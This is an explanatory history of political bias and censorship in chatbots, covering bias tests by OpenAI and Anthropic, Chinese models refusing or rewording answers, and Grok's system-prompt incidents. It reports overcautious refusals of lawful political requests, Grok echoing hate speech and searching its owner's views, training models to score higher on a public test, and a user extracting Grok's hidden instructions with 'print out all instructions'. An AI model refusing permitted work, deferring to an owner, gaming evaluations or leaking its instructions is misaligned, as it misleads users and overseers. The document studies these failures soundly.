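GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models, including o3 (0.138) and GPT-4o (0.107). These scores are hard to interpret in practice because even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. Refusals were rare. The most common faults were personal opinions, one-sided coverage and emotional escalation.

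Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. That could be a real asymmetry in the models, or the liberal questions may have been more provocative on average, since the pairs weren't strict mirrors. In the border pair, the liberal question is why "we" fund "racist border militarization" while children die, and the conservative one is why the military isn't stopping an invasion. OpenAI also graded each answer separately, so its method compared the two sides' answers less directly than Anthropic's did.

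OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. Most of those conversations presumably weren't about politics, so the estimate is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles political questions. And if 500 million people each got ten answers a week, 0.01% would still be 500,000 answers.

### New tests and new models in 2026

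Anthropic published its prompts, so other researchers could repeat its test. Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, ran the prompts on newer models with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 scored 90%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 82%, broadly similar to Anthropic's results for the previous generation. But Grok 4.3 scored only 53%, whereas Grok 4 had scored 96% in Anthropic's test. The judge and possibly other settings had also changed, so xAI's changes to Grok may not explain the whole drop. Whatever the cause, a good score for one version is weak evidence that the next version will also score well.

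Anthropic's newer results are also hard to compare with earlier ones. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was within about a percentage point of two earlier Claude models on even-handedness. It refused 4.7% of requests, the lowest rate of the three, and gave opposing perspectives nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic had changed how it graded answers in unusual formats, which shifted the older models' scores slightly, so Sonnet 5's 4.7% shouldn't be compared with the 3% reported for Sonnet 4.5 in November. In its July summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic said only that the model's results on bias and several other safeguards were comparable to Opus 4.8's.

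Developers can also train models to do well on a public test. Phan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on roughly 1,000 prompts designed to make its treatment of opposing sides more consistent. Its score on Anthropic's test rose from 82% to 98%, higher than any leading model they tried. Their prompts differed substantially from Anthropic's, so the model had learned something more general than the answers to one test. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) followed Anthropic's test more closely, using 3,240 new training pairs built from the test's 60 categories and nine task types. Neither team did anything improper, but if commercial developers do the same, high scores will become less informative about how models handle topics outside those categories.

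Both companies built their tests around American politics. Anthropic says so in its caveats, and OpenAI began with American English, though it says early results elsewhere look similar. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests for bias between countries, which questions about abortion or gun control would miss, by giving models legally equivalent scenarios that involve different countries. Its control pairs help separate a reaction to the countries from ordinary variation in the answers. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 had the largest gaps. They rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of the main pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models.

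All of these tests except *PoliticsBench* mostly examine single answers to short requests. A user who mentions their politics in passing and then chats for an hour might get different treatment, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that their method wouldn't detect the difference.

### Equal treatment and neutral positions

A chatbot could do well on a test of even-handed help by writing equally good speeches for and against immigration, yet still favour one side whenever someone asks for its opinion. Similarly, a debating coach can train both teams well and still vote for the same party every year.

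Phan and colleagues measured consistency and centrism separately. After they trained Qwen3-14B to be consistent, its choices between American policy proposals also became more centrist. They warn that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the position most people would agree on, and suggest that developers might instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly chosen people who deliberate and recommend policy. That target would also have critics. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) concludes that true political neutrality is impossible and that developers can only approximate it.

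Equal treatment isn't always desirable. In October 2023, according to The Washington Post, Alexa repeatedly said that the 2020 election had been "stolen". Few people would want a chatbot to support that claim and its denial equally. Anthropic wants Claude to make the best case for "most viewpoints" when asked, so someone at Anthropic has to decide which viewpoints to exclude. The people who choose topics for the paired prompts face the same decision, because they won't include a position they consider beyond debate.

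### When a chatbot refuses both sides

The chatbot refused 12 of 40 requests for speeches against immigration and 4 of 40 requests for speeches supporting it. Its developer could close the gap by cutting the first number to 4, raising the second to 12, or making the chatbot refuse all 80 requests. A test that reports only the difference would give zero in each case, but users would get very different products.

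Within two hours of the video's appearance, Amazon staff had also blocked the question about Harris. Fox Business reported that Amazon later added overrides for all candidates and a number of election-related questions. When The Washington Post asked which candidate was better, Alexa sometimes replied that it didn't think "bots should influence elections", which is itself an opinion on a disputed question. Refusing questions about every candidate may also have affected Harris and Trump unequally, because Harris had entered the race only in July and people may have had more to learn about her than about Trump.

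Companies have good reasons to refuse election questions. Alexa had a poor record on election facts, and Google and Microsoft had also stopped their chatbots from answering such questions. But a company that refuses has still decided that avoiding a bad answer matters more than giving a useful one. If its chatbot refuses equally for both sides, users also have no pair of mismatched responses to post.

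Researchers can catch this by measuring helpfulness as well as balance. Anthropic reports refusals separately for that reason, and Phan and colleagues score how helpful each answer is, so a chatbot that hedges on everything scores well on balance and badly on helpfulness. When Phan and colleagues added Anthropic's published even-handedness instructions to Claude models, the wording became more balanced but the answers became less helpful by about the same amount, so the average of the two scores hardly changed.

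## 2025 to 2026: Chinese chatbots that delete, refuse or reword

Chinese chatbots are easier to test for political slant than ChatGPT or Claude, because the Chinese government publishes its position on Taiwan, Xinjiang and many other subjects. A tester therefore knows in advance which way a slanted answer should lean, without first having to decide what an unslanted one would look like. This makes Chinese chatbots a useful check on the claim that smooth methods hide a dispute without resolving it. If a developer replaces refusals with fluent answers that follow the official line, users are subject to the same control but are less likely to notice it.

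China's policy of censoring chatbots is public. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe rules from August 2023 that require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that harms "the nation's image". Companies whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment before launch, and regulators audit how models answer politically sensitive questions. Crude methods therefore deserve only limited credit for exposing the policy, though they could still show users which topics a company restricted and how.

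### What DeepSeek's users saw

In January 2025 an app from the Chinese company DeepSeek, running its new R1 model, became the most downloaded in Apple's App Store. Users abroad soon asked it about Tiananmen Square, where Chinese troops killed hundreds, perhaps thousands, of pro-democracy protesters in 1989.

Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, reported that the app began typing about the Tiananmen Square massacre, then deleted the text and wrote, "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." It did the same with several paragraphs on human rights violations against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square ‘Tank Man’ Photo* (2025) confirmed that this also happened when the user asked only about a famous picture of a man with grocery bags in front of tanks. DeepSeek named "Tank Man",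 gave the date and reached the word "Tiananmen" before the stock line replaced the answer. The question hadn't named the square, so something was probably checking the answer as the model wrote it.

Other users got the stock line immediately. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, asked DeepSeek what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and in Ohio in 1970, when soldiers shot students at Kent State University. It refused the first question and answered the second in detail. The Dispatch repeated his test and got very similar results.

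The third kind of control was a fluent answer that followed the official line. In Radio Free Asia's *How does DeepSeek answer sensitive questions about China?* (2025), DeepSeek gave one question a stock refusal until reporters asked it in Chinese. It then wrote at length about learning from history, the people-centred Communist Party and the "Chinese dream". But DeepSeek's reply on Taiwan in Global Voices' *‘Let’s talk about something else’* (2025) was fairly balanced, and distinguished the island's de facto independence from its disputed legal status.

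### What sits in the service and what sits in the model

DeepSeek ran R1 as an online service and also let anyone download its weights, the numbers that training produces. Outsiders could so check which controls remained when they ran the model on their own computers.

Filters on DeepSeek's servers made the answers disappear. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how these filters monitor both questions and answers, and interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive topics. They are probably the crudest guardrail in this history, because users could briefly read the text that the company was trying to withhold.

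Refusals and official-line answers can also come from the model itself. In one of the main studies of the downloadable version, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected questions in four steps:

1. They drew up 96 categories of sensitive topics, using an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet.
2. They gathered questions on those topics from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more.
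3. They removed any question that at least one of three American models treated as unsafe.
4. They put the rest to R1 and kept those it censored.

The third step matters because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on Chinese topics that had looked suitable. It did so because many of the prompts were harmful in ways unrelated to Chinese politics.

About 10,030 questions remained. R1 gave a standardised pro-China answer to 97.3% of them and refused the other 2.7%. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it wrote that Taiwan had been part of China's "sacred territory since ancient times" and gave no history of the movement. Naseh and colleagues kept only the questions that triggered censorship, so these percentages don't measure how often R1 censors its answers.

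| What the user gets | Where the control probably sits | How the user could notice |
|---|---|---|
| An answer that disappears | A filter in the hosted service | By watching the screen |
| "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope" | The same filter, which uses this line to replace deleted answers | From the refusal |
| "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question" | The downloadable model | From the refusal |
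| A fluent answer that follows the official line | The downloadable model | By already knowing the subject |

R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Naseh and colleagues found that the reasoning section was empty whenever the model refused or gave a standardised answer. This was a subtler sign of a guardrail, since a user would have to know about the pattern to recognise it.

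Some evidence suggests that less of the control is in the model itself. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1 with mostly Western models on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics. R1's answers clearly diverged from the other models' answers, but answers from a copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. If the control were entirely in the weights, both copies should have diverged. Amazon may run the model differently, or trained-in censorship may depend heavily on the question, in which case testing questions chosen because R1 censored them would exaggerate the effect.

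Meyer tried a much smaller model on his laptop, which DeepSeek had made by training another company's open model on R1's output. It discussed Tiananmen and the Uyghurs but refused to say whether President Xi Jinping had done any bad things. It answered the same question about Donald Trump.

### How often Chinese models refuse or mislead

Pan and Xu's study in the journal PNAS Nexus covers four Chinese models and five American ones, some from 2023 and some from 2025. They asked 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each, in Chinese and, for all but one model, in English. They drew the questions from human rights reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on social media.

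When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

Pan and Xu also counted "completely inaccurate" responses, which failed to convey the key parts of the correct answer. DeepSeek had the highest rate, at about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Refusals can't have been counted as inaccurate, because BaiChuan refused 60% of the time but had an inaccuracy rate of only about 8%. If the 22% is a share of all DeepSeek's responses, including refusals, about 34% of the answers it actually gave (22/64) were completely inaccurate. If Pan and Xu had already excluded refusals, the figure is 22%.

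The inaccurate answers took three forms. Some disputed the question's premise, as when one model replied that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main point, as when a model described China's management of the internet without mentioning censorship. Still others were false, as when a model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. That could be an ordinary mistake by a weak model. The American models' error rate gives a rough idea of how many such mistakes to expect without censorship.

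Chinese models could also refuse more because of their training data, their market or their limited abilities. Pan and Xu checked this with 30 less sensitive questions and found a much smaller gap between Chinese and American models. A generally weaker model should have done badly on those too. Pan and Xu still make no causal claim. Some of the models' refusals were also not ones a censor would obviously want. For example, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

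In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues ran a stricter paired-prompt test on newer models. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, divided equally among settings in China, a foreign country and an invented place. Within each matched set, only the city names and the word for the government changed. The four Chinese models, including current versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in invented places. One of them, Kimi, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but referred the user to official channels when the city was Chinese.

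The Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government, but only 41.7% of requests to criticise it without organising anyone. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors worried more about collective action than about criticism. Someone who had seen only a few screenshots of the Tiananmen refusals could easily have concluded that the models were simply protecting the government from criticism.

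When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about other countries fell from 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because the models deflected more often. They recommended official channels or hedged heavily in response to 23% of the political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Counting these responses as failures to help widened the gap again, though not to its size in English. The Chinese-language coding was preliminary, but a test that counts only refusals would clearly miss some of the control over the models' answers.

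### From refusing to rewording

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether smoother methods hide control. The researchers tested nine small models that can answer questions about pictures. They used images of protests, dissidents, detention sites and similar subjects, plus some questions without images. Four models were successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen, so the researchers could follow one developer over time. They counted refusals separately from answers that advanced the government's account, such as one that called a detention facility a "vocational skills education and training center".

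| Model | Release | Refusals | Answers advancing the official account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

The move from refusal to rewording that Yang and colleagues describe explains only part of the change. Even if every refusal by the oldest model had turned into an official-line answer, this would account for just 9 points of the 28-point rise. Most of the increase must have come from questions that the oldest model had already answered without the official line. Newer models may recognise more of the pictures, such as those of detention camps, and so be able to reword what they show. Their typical answers were also about four times as long, which left more room for an official phrase.

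The trend isn't statistically significant, but with four models it couldn't have been. Four results can be ordered in 24 ways, so even a rise at every step has a two-sided *p*-value of 2/24, or 0.083. The models also differed in size and design, so changes in how Alibaba trained them may not be the only cause.

Judging whether an answer advances the official account is difficult too. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each scored every answer, and the table uses Claude's scores. Three human experts reviewed a sample of 200 answers and agreed only modestly with one another. Claude flagged only 44% of the answers that a majority of the experts flagged, and GPT-5.5 flagged 46%. The true rates are therefore probably higher than those in the table, by an amount that could vary from model to model.

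A smaller test, reported in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), found a similar contrast between developers. Human reviewers read four models' answers to the same 32 political questions in Chinese. Qwen answered all of them but used official framing in 94% of its answers. DeepSeek used official framing in 78% and made factual errors in 34%. GLM-Z1 refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong, although it had answered all 32 accurately and in detail in English. Counting only refusals would make Qwen look more open than GLM-Z1 in Chinese.

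Yang and colleagues call a refusal an "honest signal", because a user who gets one knows to look elsewhere. A search for typical refusal phrases found 73% of the refusals in their data but only 4.6% of the official-line answers. The slant grew while the visible sign of it mostly shrank, which is good evidence for half of the concealment claim. None of these studies measured the other half, whether users noticed or complained less. The slant wasn't hidden from everyone, since Radio Free Asia's reporters recognised official language in DeepSeek's answers within days of its rise.

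### Visible blocking, friction and flooding

Research on China's internet suggests how people react when they do notice censorship. On 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts estimated the effect from location-tagged posts. They told the Open Technology Fund that about half of Instagram's mainland users stopped using it. The other half kept their access by getting round the national firewall, and could then also open sites that the government had blocked for years. Views of Chinese-language Wikipedia pages about Tiananmen Square and Communist Party leaders rose sharply.

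Most of these people had used Instagram to look at friends' photos and follow celebrities. They wanted the app back and came across political information in the process. Hobbs and Roberts expect this effect mainly when the blocking is sudden, the service is addictive and hard to replace, the tool people use to get around the block also opens other sites, and punishment is unlikely.

DeepSeek's refusals abroad meet only some of these conditions. Users risked no punishment for asking another chatbot, and that chatbot would also answer questions on other sensitive topics. But DeepSeek hadn't suddenly taken away something they relied on, and someone who got no answer about Tiananmen could still use it for homework. The Instagram study shows that visible restrictions can send people elsewhere, but it gives little reason to expect that a chatbot's refusals usually will.

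New Books Network's *Margaret E. Roberts, "Censored"* summarises the three tools of censorship that Roberts distinguishes in her book. Fear deters people with threats of punishment, friction makes information slower or more expensive to reach, and flooding distracts or confuses people with other material. She told Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction* that friction and flooding redirect people without making the censorship obvious. They don't have to stop everyone. She has estimated that only 1% to 5% of people in China regularly get past the firewall, mostly because the rest find doing so too annoying or see no need.

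A chatbot's refusal works like friction, since the user has to spend time looking elsewhere, but the user can see that the answer is being withheld. A fluent official answer is closer to flooding. It may be more effective than flooding on social media, which leaves the true account somewhere among the distractions, because a chatbot usually gives one answer. In a talk described in Stanford APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, Roberts called sudden, visible censorship the "Achilles heel of friction". A censor who agreed would prefer rewording answers to deleting them in front of users, though there is no direct evidence that Alibaba or DeepSeek reasoned this way.

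### Companies under no state order

American developers can also train a model to give slanted answers where it used to refuse, and a test that counts refusals would miss the slant. The studies of Chinese chatbots don't show whether American developers have done this.

Models differ politically even without a government order. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and judged how positive each description was. Even among American models, they found significant differences related to progressive values. In Liu and colleagues' test, American models refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in other foreign countries. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Claude and GPT refused questions about political figures more often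 in Chinese, and noted that some refusals only mean that a model doesn't recognise the person. So a gap in refusals between countries or languages doesn't by itself prove that a state ordered it.

Exposure is more likely to change a guardrail when the company is free to remove it. Google could pause Gemini's image generation and change its policy when people complained. DeepSeek can't legally do that in China, and its models were still refusing requests about Chinese politics in 2026, long after the embarrassing screenshots.

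The disputes also differ in how answers can be checked. Whether soldiers killed protesters in 1989 is a question of fact, so Yang and colleagues could compare each answer with a documented record and a known official line without settling any question of values. Most of the disputes about ChatGPT and Gemini have no such reference. To say which way a slightly weak speech against immigration is slanted, a tester has to decide how strong it should have been or compare it with a speech for the other side.

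## 2025 to 2026: Grok's published instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can use it in an app or tag it in a post on X, Musk's social network, where it replies in public. Musk launched it in 2023 as an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning, so critics expected any slant to be the opposite of ChatGPT's or Gemini's. In 2025 users linked several of its strangest answers to its system prompt, and in May xAI began publishing that prompt. Outsiders could then compare Grok's answers with a dated record of its instructions, which they had never been able to do with ChatGPT's refusals.

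### February: sources critical of Musk and Trump

About a week after xAI released Grok 3, a user on X asked it who spread the most disinformation on the site, and told it to "print out all instructions" it followed in choosing sources. eWeek reported that Grok listed several rules the user hadn't mentioned, including one to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* credits screenshots of the rule to an account called Wyatt Walls.

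The screenshots, like Gemini's supposed account of its own instructions, were weak evidence until Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the rule. According to Fortune (2025), he said an employee had added it without asking anyone, and that xAI removed it once people pointed it out. In other posts he said Musk wasn't involved, and blamed a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

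Nobody outside xAI could check who wrote the rule or why. If Babuschkin was right, the rule reflected one employee's idea of what the company wanted. But that would also mean that one employee could change what Grok told users about the company's owner, and that users noticed the change before xAI reversed it.

Babuschkin also said that xAI left its prompts unprotected because "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do". The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) questioned this explanation, since the prompt also told Grok not to display the prompt's text. Babuschkin said that instruction was only meant to stop the text appearing in answers by accident.

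### May: "white genocide" and the decision to publish

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. Musk and Trump were both promoting the claim that South Africa has organised killings of white farmers at the time. Czopek (2025) explains in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that there is no evidence for this.

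xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The person had got round the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI didn't name the person or publish the instruction.

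*xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out that the only available wording of the instruction came from Grok itself. Grok said that its prompt told it to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to mention this even in response to unrelated questions. Users did see Grok raise the subject when asked about other things, but the reply that Czopek quotes fits less well with an instruction to accept the claim as real. It called the claim "highly debated" and mentioned a South African ruling that described it as "imagined". Grok may have misreported the instruction, or its training may have partly outweighed it.

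Users could tell something was wrong without a paired-prompt test because Grok brought up South Africa when asked about baseball. If the employee had limited the instruction to questions about South Africa, the answers might have looked like ordinary bias, and far fewer people would have noticed. This is good evidence that crude steering is easier to catch, though users didn't learn who had chosen the message.

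Around the same time, Grok also said it was "skeptical" that about six million Jews died in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that xAI hadn't said whether the same edit was responsible.

xAI promised a team to monitor Grok around the clock and new checks on who could edit the prompt. It also promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that people could comment on "every prompt change that we make to Grok", according to the statement that IT-Online printed. The collection covers the main chat assistant, the bot that replies on X and smaller features such as "Grok Explain", and SourcePulse still listed it a year later. GitHub keeps earlier versions of each file, so readers can see what xAI changed and when.

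### July: "politically incorrect" claims

In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". He also asked X users for "divisive facts" to train it on. Czopek found false claims among the replies, including one that second-hand smoke isn't real. On 4 July, Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly".

That weekend xAI added two instructions to Grok's published prompt. The first was to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", with "no need to repeat this to the user", although anyone could read the instruction on GitHub. The second was to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were "well substantiated".

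Users soon noticed a difference. On the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and had cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

The same day, Grok posted that people with Jewish surnames kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism". When asked which historical figure could best deal with "anti-white hate", it named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

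Willison guessed that the two published lines were the cause, as many others did. But on 12 July xAI blamed a separate update to the code behind the X bot, which had revived old instructions. Its engineers had run ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see whether the problem goes away, and identified three lines:

- One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
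- Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering.
- The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. Two of the three have no political content, so someone reading them in advance would have struggled to predict that Grok would praise Hitler. Willison also found that the line about offending people had never appeared in the published prompts. Two months after xAI promised to publish every change, the public record lacked one of the lines that it held responsible for its worst failure.

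The timing mostly supports xAI's account. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, and ran for 16 hours. It would have ended at about 6 p.m. Eastern time the next day, when Grok disavowed its earlier posts. But the update can't explain a thread from the weekend before it, described in MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster*, in which Grok said that Jewish executives dominated the big film studios and that critics linked this to progressive content.

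NBC News found an older answer on the same subject in which Grok criticised "antisemitic myths". The published lines are a more likely cause of the change. However, one answer from each period is weak evidence, and the weekend user had asked a leading question.

Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it was credulous to blame a prompt at all. He argued that a small edit couldn't push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI must have taken a looser approach to safety. xAI insisted that the cause was independent of the underlying model. The prompt may well explain when the posts started and stopped, with Grok's training explaining why they were so extreme. Researchers could test this by giving rival models the same three prompt lines and the same threads.

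### Grok 4 looks up Musk's views

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the Hitler posts. Users soon saw that it sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. The searches appeared on the screen, and one that Willison recorded was "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Hamas OR Gaza)". SFist's *The Grok Chatbot Is Apparently Programmed to Check for Elon Musk's Opinions* (2025) reported that people could easily get the same behaviour by asking which side Grok supported in Ukraine.

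xAI's explanation didn't involve an instruction. When someone asked "What do you think?", the company said, Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then looked for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could match them. On 15 July xAI published a new line telling Grok to answer from its own analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

If that's right, the searches came from a malfunction that happened to favour the owner's views, and nobody had decided that Grok should consult him. xAI had an obvious motive to give this explanation. But its engineers tried to stop the behaviour within a week, which they would have had less reason to do if Musk had ordered it.

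The same update dealt with an after-effect of the Hitler posts. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. The old instructions were no longer in the prompt, but the meme they had led to still appeared in search results.

### Running the old prompts again

Because xAI had published its prompts, outsiders could test them. A model can give different answers to the same question, with probabilities that depend on its weights and its system prompt. Editing the prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone with access to the model and both versions of the prompt can ask the same questions many times under each. Any difference too large to be chance must come from the edit.

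Retraining changes the model's weights. Developers often retire the old version, and outsiders can't run it again unless they have its weights. Even when both versions are available, the developer has usually changed the training data, the feedback and other things at once, so outsiders can measure a change in the answers but can't tell what caused it.

The New York Times ran the prompt version of this test in September 2025. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the design:

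1. Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.
2. They reached Grok through its API, the interface for software developers, and gave it the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates.
3. They asked the questions under each prompt and compared the answers.

They did this repeatedly and examined thousands of answers. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* adds that Grok's answers moved sharply to the left just after the Hitler posts, then back to the right within days.

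| Date | Change to the prompt | Example of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | None; this is the starting point | Grok wouldn't say which side had been more violent since 2016 without "neutral statistics" |
| 6 July | xAI had allowed "politically incorrect" claims | The left was associated with more violent incidents |
| 8 July | xAI removed that line | The number of genders was "potentially infinite" |
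| 11 July | xAI told Grok not to "blindly trust" mainstream media | There were two genders, and the earlier idea was "subjective fluff" |

By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times, as quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

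The split of 27 questions moving right and 14 moving left is less lopsided than the headlines suggested. A fair coin tossed 41 times would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time, so the totals are only modest evidence of a general move to the right. The pattern by subject is more informative, and it suggests that xAI couldn't use a short instruction to move Grok's answers on every issue in the same direction.

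The Times' best control was a version of Grok for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which suggests that the slant in Grok's answers on X came mainly from the prompt. However, xAI introduced Grok 4 between 8 and 11 July, so comparing answers from those two dates isolates the prompt's effect only if the reporters used the same model for both.

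Some changes closely followed Musk's complaints. New England Public Media (2025) reports that after Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer became "low fertility rates", one of his concerns. On 15 July, xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers.

Academic researchers have also used the published prompts. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of ways to audit models for ideological bias, used Grok 4's prompt as its realistic example and compared it with a version that its researchers had rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest that their method also works on long commercial prompts, but this part of the study used only one altered version.

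### What the published prompts leave out

A published prompt doesn't show what data xAI trained Grok on, or how its raters scored answers. Musk publicly asked for "divisive facts", but someone reading the prompt on GitHub can't tell whether xAI used them or what difference they made. xAI can also change a prompt faster than outsiders can study it. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) prints excerpts from several edits that xAI made to its "Ask Grok" prompt within one week.

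The collection may also be incomplete, as the July failure showed. Grok's website later exposed the prompts behind its personas, the characters users can choose to talk to. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that one prompt included instructions to convince users of conspiracy theories, such as that "a secret global cabal" controls the world. xAI presumably meant that persona as entertainment, but someone reading the line without that context could easily mistake it for the company's policy on ordinary answers.

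In November 2025, Grok ranked Musk above Jesus as a role model and predicted Musk would beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match. Musk said users had tricked it. *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon* (Kirschenbaum, 2026) recounts that others suspected xAI had trained it on feedback that rewarded flattery. The flattery was as easy to see as the earlier failures, but this time nobody produced an instruction that explained it.

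A 2026 comparison of two Grok releases shows that changes in the chatbot's answers are much harder to attribute to a cause when the model changes. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared 250 conversations about abortion with Grok 3, collected in February, with 250 with Grok 4.3, collected in July. Simulated users each claimed one of five political identities, and another model scored the replies that took a stance. For strongly liberal users, the average score fell from 9.24 to 4.41. For moderately liberal users it was 5.05 both times, but the share of replies that took a stance fell from 29% to 15%.

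Those averages come from 22 to 44 answers each, so they are rough, and even a much larger sample wouldn't show what caused the change. The same problem applies to the steep fall in Grok's even-handedness score between Grok 4 and Grok 4.3.

### Did critics object to the secrecy or the direction?

The reactions to Grok help show what people disliked about guardrails. Someone who objected only to hidden steering should have minded the July line on "politically incorrect" claims less than the February rule about Musk and Trump, because xAI published the July line itself, while anyone who objected to the direction of the steering would have minded both.

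Publishing Grok's instructions didn't satisfy the July critics. The users in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article complained of a rightward tilt, and MS NOW's columnist quoted the public prompt and called Musk's vision of "anti-woke" AI gruesome. Grok's political direction clearly mattered to them. But Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) called Grok 4's searches for Musk's views "far more insidious" than the antisemitic posts, although the posts were far more offensive. That objection is mainly about one man's influence over the answers, and it would apply equally to a left-wing owner.

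The Hitler posts are a poor test, because people of all politics condemned them. Even a conservative outlet used the headline *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts*. Milder answers are more revealing. In early 2026, people on X compared chatbots' yes-or-no answers on whether Trump was right to authorise a strike on Iran. Fox News reported that Grok answered "yes" and ChatGPT "no", while Gemini and Claude called the question too nuanced. Katie Miller, a podcast host and former Trump administration adviser, praised Grok for "truth-seeking". ChatGPT's answer was just as direct, so a liking for directness probably doesn't explain her praise.

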